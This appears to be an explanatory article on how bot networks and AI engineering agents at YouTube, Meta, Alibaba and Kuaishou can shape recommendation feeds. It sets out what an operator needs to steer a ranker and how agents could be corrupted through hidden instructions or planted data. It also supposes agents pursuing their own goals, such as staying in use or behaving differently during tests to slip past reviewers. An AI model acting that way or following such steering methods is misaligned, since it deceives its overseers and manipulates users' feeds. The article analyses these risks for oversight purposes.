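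Before training on MS MARCO, a standard collection of search data, a system called Contriever favored human-written text. On questions about scientific claims, its top result was a relevant human-written passage 27.7% of the time and a relevant AI-written one 22.7% of the time. After the training, the figures were 24.0% and 31.0%. Other systems had no consistent preference before this training, but every system tested favored AI-written text after it.

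These were search systems, and a social feed may not have the same bias. X's ranker predicts what users will do, so AI-written posts would gain an advantage if people engaged with them more. If a platform found a bias that came from training, Xion and Nejdl's results suggest that changing the training data could reduce it.

### What an operator would need

To steer a live feed, an operator needs five things at once: enough accounts that survive detection, engagement that counts in the ranking, knowledge of what the ranker rewards, a ranking model that retrains on recent data, and a cost below the benefit. If each condition had an independent 70% chance of holding, all five would hold about 17% of the time. In practice they are linked, because when the platform removes an account, that account also stops supplying engagement and information. The operator can also choose a platform where the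 conditions are favorable.

The number of accounts needed depends on how much other activity the model learns from. The vote-counting campaign's 2,000 accounts produce 10,000 posts and replies a day. In a county where 5,000 people each take 20 actions a day, that would be about 9% of all activity. On a platform with 100 million equally active users, it would be 0.0005%, half the smallest share of playlists that Baumann and Mendler-Dünner tested. Actions aren't equivalent to playlists, and a model may not learn about one county separately, but steering the algorithm locally looks much more feasible than steering it nationally.

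AI agents make it easier to run many accounts that don't look alike. Truong and colleagues suggest requiring accounts that post at very high rates to prove they are human, but a swarm whose accounts each post five times a day would avoid that check. Platforms would do better to look for coordination, as Yang and Menczer did with fox8. They could also examine what the accounts promote. In *SemanticShield*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used lightweight behavioral checks to find suspicious users, then had a language model audit the items involved. This worked against six kinds of attack and some the system hadn't seen before, but the tests predate Nguyen and colleagues' coordinated agents by a year.

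Accounts that survive are of little use if they don't affect the ranking. IntelEye's comments attracted little engagement, and on X many fake likes don't directly raise a post's score. Agents can produce a more convincing history than a script that only likes posts, because they can follow people, hold conversations and develop apparent interests. Platforms can respond by giving new or unverified accounts less weight in the training data. If each counted for a tenth as much as an established account, 60 fake playlists would have roughly the effect of six. This would also reduce the influence of genuine newcomers, and it would do little against cyborg propaganda, which real people post from established accounts.

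The operator also needs to know what the ranker rewards, but imperfect knowledge can be enough. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner's best method for small groups relied on knowing how common each song was in the training data. When they estimated this from public streaming counts instead, a group with 1% of the playlists kept over 85% of the amplification, and a group with 0.1% kept about half. Nguyen and colleagues' agents had no access to the recommender's code and adapted to what it showed their own accounts. Agents could do this trial and error with less effort than people. A platform could hinder this by changing the ranking often or adding some randomness to feeds. It could also publish less about its algorithm, but that would make it harder for independent researchers to find problems.

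Platforms have their best opportunity to intervene when they retrain the model. In the playlist study and in Nguyen and colleagues' tests, the model learned from data that included every altered playlist or fake account. A platform could instead wait before training on new accounts' activity and delete the data from any account it removed in the meantime. If it removed 5% of the remaining fake accounts each day, about half would be gone after two weeks and nearly four-fifths after 30 days. The delay would also make the feed slower to respond to real news. Agents could wait out the delay, but each extra week would give the platform more time to detect them.

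The last condition is that steering must be worth the money. Nguyen and colleagues' agents took about 24 minutes and tens of thousands of tokens (the word fragments that language models process) to get an item into the top ten, while earlier methods needed hours of training or millions of tokens. Computing may therefore cost less than the accounts.

In an example from Baumann and Mendler-Dünner, a song earns $40 from 10,000 streams, and an amplification of 25 raises that to $1,000. If an operator needed 60 fake accounts to gain the extra $960, the scheme would lose money once each account cost more than $16. Platforms could therefore stop some commercial schemes by making accounts more expensive or refusing to pay for fake engagement. But a government that wants to lower turnout in one county might pay far more than $16 per account.

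## How agents could influence the algorithm from inside

Google, Meta and several Chinese companies now use AI agents as engineers that can rewrite their recommendation algorithms. These agents are much closer to controlling the algorithms than any botnet, whose fake accounts can only add to the data the algorithms learn from. But people at these companies still choose the metrics used to judge which changes succeed.

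### YouTube's fast and slow loops

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Recommendation System*, describe how agents built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro improve the model that ranks videos on YouTube's watch page. The process has six steps:

1. An engineer gives the agents a research idea.
2. In the fast loop, an offline agent wakes every five minutes. It proposes changes, typically about ten lines in a model definition of about a thousand, and writes a short reason for each.
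3. The offline agent trains a model with each change and scores it on past data, so no users see it yet.
4. In the slow loop, an online agent runs once a day. It ranks the candidates, starts live tests of the best ones on real traffic and ends tests that look unpromising.
5. The online agent adds the live results to a shared journal, which lists every change tried so far and its scores. Both agents read the journal before they propose or rank anything else.
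6. Engineers review the results of the live tests.

YouTube tests changes in a fast loop using offline scores, which take hours but can mislead, so it also needs a slow loop of live tests, which are more reliable but take days or weeks. The journal lets the fast loop avoid the kinds of change that scored well offline and then failed with real users.

The table shows the main gains, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. Wang and colleagues don't name either metric.

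| What the agents changed | YouTube-level metric | Metric for the part of the site they changed |
|---|---|---|
| Training method | +0.06% (0.03 to 0.09) | +0.12% (0.05 to 0.19) |
| Model structure | +0.06% (0.02 to 0.11) | +0.14% (0.08 to 0.21) |
| Model structure, refined | −0.02% (−0.05 to 0.01) | +0.12% (0.05 to 0.19) |
| Reward function | +0.05% (0.02 to 0.08) | +0.17% (0.13 to 0.22) |
| Numbers in the reward function | +0.05% (0.01 to 0.08) | +0.21% (0.13 to 0.29) |

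These gains are normal for a mature system. On average, the agents' improvements beat 64% of the launches engineers had made by hand over six months on the YouTube-level metric, and 73% on the narrower metric. The agents ran about 100 experiments a week, compared with one to ten under the manual process, so they could pick their launches from a much larger pool. The results therefore don't show that agents have better ideas than engineers.

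The language model cost about $20,000 over six months, or roughly $8 per experiment if the agents kept up 100 experiments a week. This excludes the computing needed to train the ranking models. Gemini 2.5 Pro is now an old model. It did clearly better than the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash in a comparison on one of the tasks, so newer models would probably do better still.

### The agent that rewrote the reward

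Most of these changes helped YouTube's model score higher on its existing reward function. That function scores what happens after a recommendation, and the model learns to rank videos to get a high total score, so changing the function changes what the feed favors.

One of the offline agent's roles is to write new reward functions. It queries user logs for patterns, such as whether people watch shared videos for longer, and writes a formula based on what it finds. It compares formulas by checking how well the predictions of models trained on them match some other behavior, such as long watches. Comparing them by how accurately a model learns to predict each formula would favor the ones that are easy to predict. For example, a model that only has to predict clicks will make smaller errors than one that has to predict clicks and satisfaction.

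The formula that won had a new factor *F*:

$$\text{old reward} = (A + B) \times C \qquad \text{new reward} = F \times (A + B) \times C$$

*F* depends on whether the user is actively engaging with content on the site. Wang and colleagues don't disclose what *A*, *B* and *C* are, or exactly how the agent calculates *F*.

A multiplying factor can reverse how two videos rank. Suppose *C* is 1, and *A* + *B* is 10 for one video and 7 for another. If *F* is 0.5 for the first video and 0.9 for the second, their rewards become 5 and 6.3, and the model learns to prefer the second video. This might be good for users if, for instance, the first video mostly plays to people who have fallen asleep, or bad for them if the second keeps people active by making them angry. Wang and colleagues say the agents' rewards align better with long-term satisfaction, but outsiders can't check this without knowing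 the metrics.

In a later change, the agent tuned four numbers in the reward, judging them only by how real users behaved in live tests, with no offline scores. It improved both metrics in two weeks, after engineers had tried and failed to do so for several months.

### How much freedom other companies give their agents

Mu, Hu and colleagues (2026) list "human-free operation" among their goals for Alibaba's *EvoRec*. One of its agents searches research papers and technical blogs for ideas, and another edits the code and trains the model. A third turns past results into written rules for later rounds, and a fourth coordinates the rest. In round 24 of an optimization run, the agents replaced the model's loss function, the formula that measures its errors during training, and offline accuracy rose by 1.18%. In a seven-day live test on an advertising platform in Southeast Asia, the finished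 model increased ad revenue by 1.85%.

EvoRec's agents still worked toward accuracy measures that people had chosen. The new loss function changed how the model learned to predict users' choices, but not which choices count as good. YouTube's reward agent therefore had more influence over goals than EvoRec's agents did, even though people are more involved in YouTube's process.

*SR-Agent* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes agents on the shopping platform of Kuaishou, a Chinese video company. The agents can't change the ranking model, only the rules that the platform applies after ranking, such as how many similar products it may show. In one case, three nearly identical massagers appeared in the same list because they were in different catalog categories, and the agents could propose merging the categories.

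The agents in SR-Agent choose from four kinds of action with fixed limits. For example, they can move a similarity threshold by at most 0.15 in one update. They can't write the code that serves recommendations or change the model's objectives. Each update has to fix the cases that prompted it, do no damage in a replay of past traffic, get a person's approval and pass a live test. The platform reverses the update if a protected metric gets worse. Orders rose by 0.71% in a one-month test, and the time for a round of improvements fell from two or three weeks to three to five days. The tests of EvoRec and SR-Agent aren't comparable, but SR-Agent shows that tightly limited agents can still be useful.

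Meta has described several systems of its own. Meta (2026) reported that with its Ranking Engineer Agent, three engineers could propose improvements to eight advertising models, work that once took two engineers per model. Engineers approve the agent's plan and computing budget before it starts. In *MLE Agents*, Li, Liang and Raj (2026) gave agents a month to improve the model that ranks search suggestions. The agents tried 1,097 changes and kept 325, and the final model increased the number of searches by 0.23% (±0.15 percentage points). Engineers set the objective and reviewed the final model.

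Another Meta system lets an agent adjust a live recommender directly. In *CORAL* (Azhar, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), an agent decides every three days how many candidate videos each source may contribute, and applies the new settings itself. Ordinary code keeps the settings within a fixed budget. Viewing sessions rose by 0.16%. A person supervises the agent, but Azhar and colleagues expect automated checks to gradually replace this supervision as confidence in the agent grows.

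Agents also work on Kuaishou's main video feed. *AgentX* (2026) reports that in three weeks the agents turned 374 ideas into 10 changes good enough to launch. Eight of those changes were for the main feed, and together they increased the time people spent in the app by 0.561%. TikTok doesn't appear to have published a comparable system, but it may have one. X has released the code for its feed, but the code alone doesn't show whether a person or an agent wrote it.

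| System | What the agents can change | Where people decide |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube's agents | Model code, including the reward function | Initial idea; review of live results |
| EvoRec | Model code, including the loss function | Accuracy measures |
| MLE Agents | Model code and training settings | Objective; final model |
| CORAL | Live settings within fixed ranges | Supervision while the agent runs |
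| AgentX | Code, and settings on an approved list | Choice of ideas; changes that breach a limit |
| SR-Agent | Four kinds of rule applied after ranking | Every update, before its live test |

Agents working on recommendation algorithms still do more ordinary engineering than invention. *AutoRSE* (2026), a benchmark that gives agents 12 hours to improve a strong recommendation algorithm, found that they succeeded on five of six tasks, by 16.1% on average. They rarely improved the core algorithm, and most of their gains came from refining the engineering around it. But an agent can change what a feed favors just by editing one weight.

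### Agents that choose one person's feed

Some agents take instructions from users instead of engineers. With the system that Xu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Shape Your Feed*, built at Meta, a user can ask for fewer political videos or less clickbait. A language model scores each post by how well it fits the request, drops posts that clearly go against it and ranks the rest by

$$\text{score} = \alpha \times \text{fit} + (1 - \alpha) \times \text{predicted engagement}$$

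Meta runs the system, so it sets α, the weight given to a user's stated preference over predicted engagement. Suppose a user asks for gardening. A gardening post has a fit of 0.9 with that request and predicted engagement of 0.2, while a post about a political row has a fit of 0.1 and predicted engagement of 0.8. If α is 0.3, the political post ranks higher, by 0.59 to 0.41. If α is 0.6, the gardening post ranks higher, by 0.62 to 0.38. The two tie when α is about 0.43.

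An agent could also work outside the platform. *AgentRecommender* (Sato, 2026) proposes agents that build a recommender for the user to run, so that the platform's interests no longer determine what the user sees. This could be a good defense against a feed that favors anger. But a company whose agent chose the feeds of 100 million people would have much of the influence that platforms have now. Attackers could also target the agent, for example with planted posts.

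### Three ways it could go wrong

The most likely failure is that agents, without any bad intent, could improve a proxy metric in a way that makes the feed worse for its users. Something like this has already happened on a small scale. The first version of Meta's search agents had to improve click prediction, but that metric gave too much weight to easy cases, where people were obviously looking for a particular page. Offline gains often failed to carry over to real users, and engineers had to replace the metric. The second version's winning model made search suggestions load more slowly. Li and colleagues point out that an agent told only to improve quality won't raise that kind of trade-off on its own.

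Neither problem did much harm. On a social feed, the neglected side effect could be anger instead of loading time. Twitter's engagement ranking was already showing people angrier posts in 2023, when engineers were changing it by hand. Agents that try ten times as many ways to increase replies might find more that work by starting arguments.

Agents can also mistake noise for improvement. Zhang, Chen and Xiao (2026), in *AutoLR*, describe this problem at the Chinese company NetEase and call it the "KEEP ratchet". Their agents keep and build on any change that scores well enough offline, but scores vary from one training run to the next. Suppose this variation has a standard deviation of 0.001 and the agents try 100 changes that do nothing. The luckiest would score about 0.0025 too high, enough to pass a threshold of 0.001, and later changes would build on a gain that never existed. NetEase's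 software could have adjusted the threshold for noise, but that feature was off in the setup that Zhang and colleagues audited. Live tests should expose most of these false gains, so they probably waste effort more than they harm users.

Second, someone could corrupt the agents, though the possible routes are speculative. An employee or intruder could change their instructions, or an attacker could try to influence them through what they read. EvoRec's research agent takes ideas from papers and blogs, so someone could publish a method that favors their own content, or hide instructions in the text. YouTube's reward agent looks for patterns in user logs, so a botnet could try to plant one, though it would need an enormous number of accounts on a site that size. A flaw in a popular language model could also affect several companies at once, since MLE Agents, EvoRec and SR-Agent all ran on versions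 of Claude.

A corrupted change would still have to do well in a live test, which is harder for some goals than others. The people behind the vote-counting campaign would struggle to get an engineer to approve a rule that promotes posts about one county's election office. Giving replies more weight would also help them, and that change might do well in the test without any tampering.

Finally, the agents could pursue goals of their own, such as keeping themselves in use or favoring posts that help other agents. This would require a goal that lasts from one run to the next, which memory makes possible in principle. CORAL's agent reads its own written assessments from the last three cycles, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face picked up goals from one another through a message board. None of the papers on these systems reports agents doing this in a deployed recommender, but that is only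 mildly reassuring, because the researchers were mostly measuring engagement and cost, and the signs could be easy to miss.

The three failures depend on the same four conditions to different degrees:

| Condition | Harmful proxy metric | Corrupted agents | Agents with their own goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write access to code or settings | Needed, even if people approve each change | Needed | Needed |
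| Freedom to change the objective | Not needed, because people may have chosen a bad one | Helpful, but a change of settings may be enough | Helpful, but a change of settings may be enough |
| Weak review | Reviewers don't measure the harm | Reviewers don't see whom the change benefits | Reviewers miss a pattern across many changes |
| Effects too small or slow for tests to catch | Harm builds up over many launches | Each test shows only a slight bias | Agents keep each change small or behave differently during tests |

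A harmful proxy metric is the failure that could happen most easily because it requires no deception, whereas agents with their own goals would have to get past reviewers repeatedly.

### Do tests, limits and sign-off keep agents as tools?

Many engineers would say that these worries ignore how companies launch changes. Live tests would show whether a change drove users away, limits on other metrics would stop an agent from improving one metric at the expense of the rest, and a person would have to approve the result. On this view, the agents are tools, like the automatic tuning software that platforms have used for years.

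Live tests are a good defense against sudden damage. If an agent's change filled YouTube's feed with junk, it would probably fail its live test within days. But these tests run on real users, and YouTube's online agent assigns traffic to new models without waiting for approval, so users can be exposed to a change before any engineer has reviewed its results. On a site with a billion users, a test on 1% of them would involve 10 million people.

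Live tests are less likely to catch harm that builds slowly. EvoRec's test lasted a week and SR-Agent's a month, while the six-month reranking trial on Facebook, Reddit and X lowered polarization by only 0.027 standard deviations. A platform could detect an effect that small with about 21,500 people in each group, which would be easy for YouTube. What companies choose to measure is a bigger problem than how many users they can test, because the platform would have to survey people about polarization, and the published tests track things like searches, orders and viewing time.

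*Decoding ML Decision* (Yun, Wu and colleagues, 2026) addresses part of the time problem. It describes a system they built at Meta that turns an operator's stated aims into ranking policies and rejects policies whose gains don't hold up over a six-month window. This should catch a benefit that fades, but not a harm that nobody included among the metrics.

The limits on metrics vary widely in strength. In the instructions Wang and colleagues published, the limits are sentences in the online agent's prompt, such as one telling it not to let a metric rise by more than 1%. A language model can misread or ignore a sentence, although engineers would see the metric in the final review. CORAL's budget and SR-Agent's ranges are safer because ordinary code enforces them. At Kuaishou, AgentX blocks a change automatically only when a protected metric gets much worse. A moderate decline sends the change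 to a person, who can approve it if the benefit is large enough. This is a sensible way to run a business, but the protection then depends on the reviewer's judgment.

A limit on each change may also do little to limit the combined effect. If ten launches in a row each raised a harmful metric by 0.5%, all ten would pass a 1% limit and the metric would end up 5.1% higher. A test could easily miss a 0.02% decline in something users care about if its precision were similar to that for YouTube's site-wide metric, where the intervals extend about 0.03 points or more to either side. Fifty such declines would add up to about 1%.

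Human sign-off is the hardest protection to judge from outside. Wang and colleagues describe engineers reviewing the metrics from live tests but don't mention anyone reading the code, though Google may well require that separately. Reading it would help a lot with the reward function, where a single new factor can change what the whole feed favors while the test results still look good. Ten lines of code with a written explanation are quick to read, but a team that used to run a few experiments a week now has to keep up with agents running about 100, even if only a few of those reach a launch decision.

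Companies also plan to rely less on people. Meta has such a plan for CORAL, and Zhang and colleagues want to extend automation at NetEase to live tests and full launches, which engineers still control. If those plans succeed, agents that now meet one or two of the four conditions could meet more, without anyone having decided to give them control.

A long-term comparison group would make that safer. A platform could keep a small share of users on a version of the feed without the agents' changes and compare them with everyone else after six months or a year. Fifty declines of 0.02% would each be too small to notice, but the combined 1% drop would be obvious. The comparison would have to cover anger, trust and regret as well as watch time, and outside researchers would need access to the results to know whether the agents had made the feed worse.
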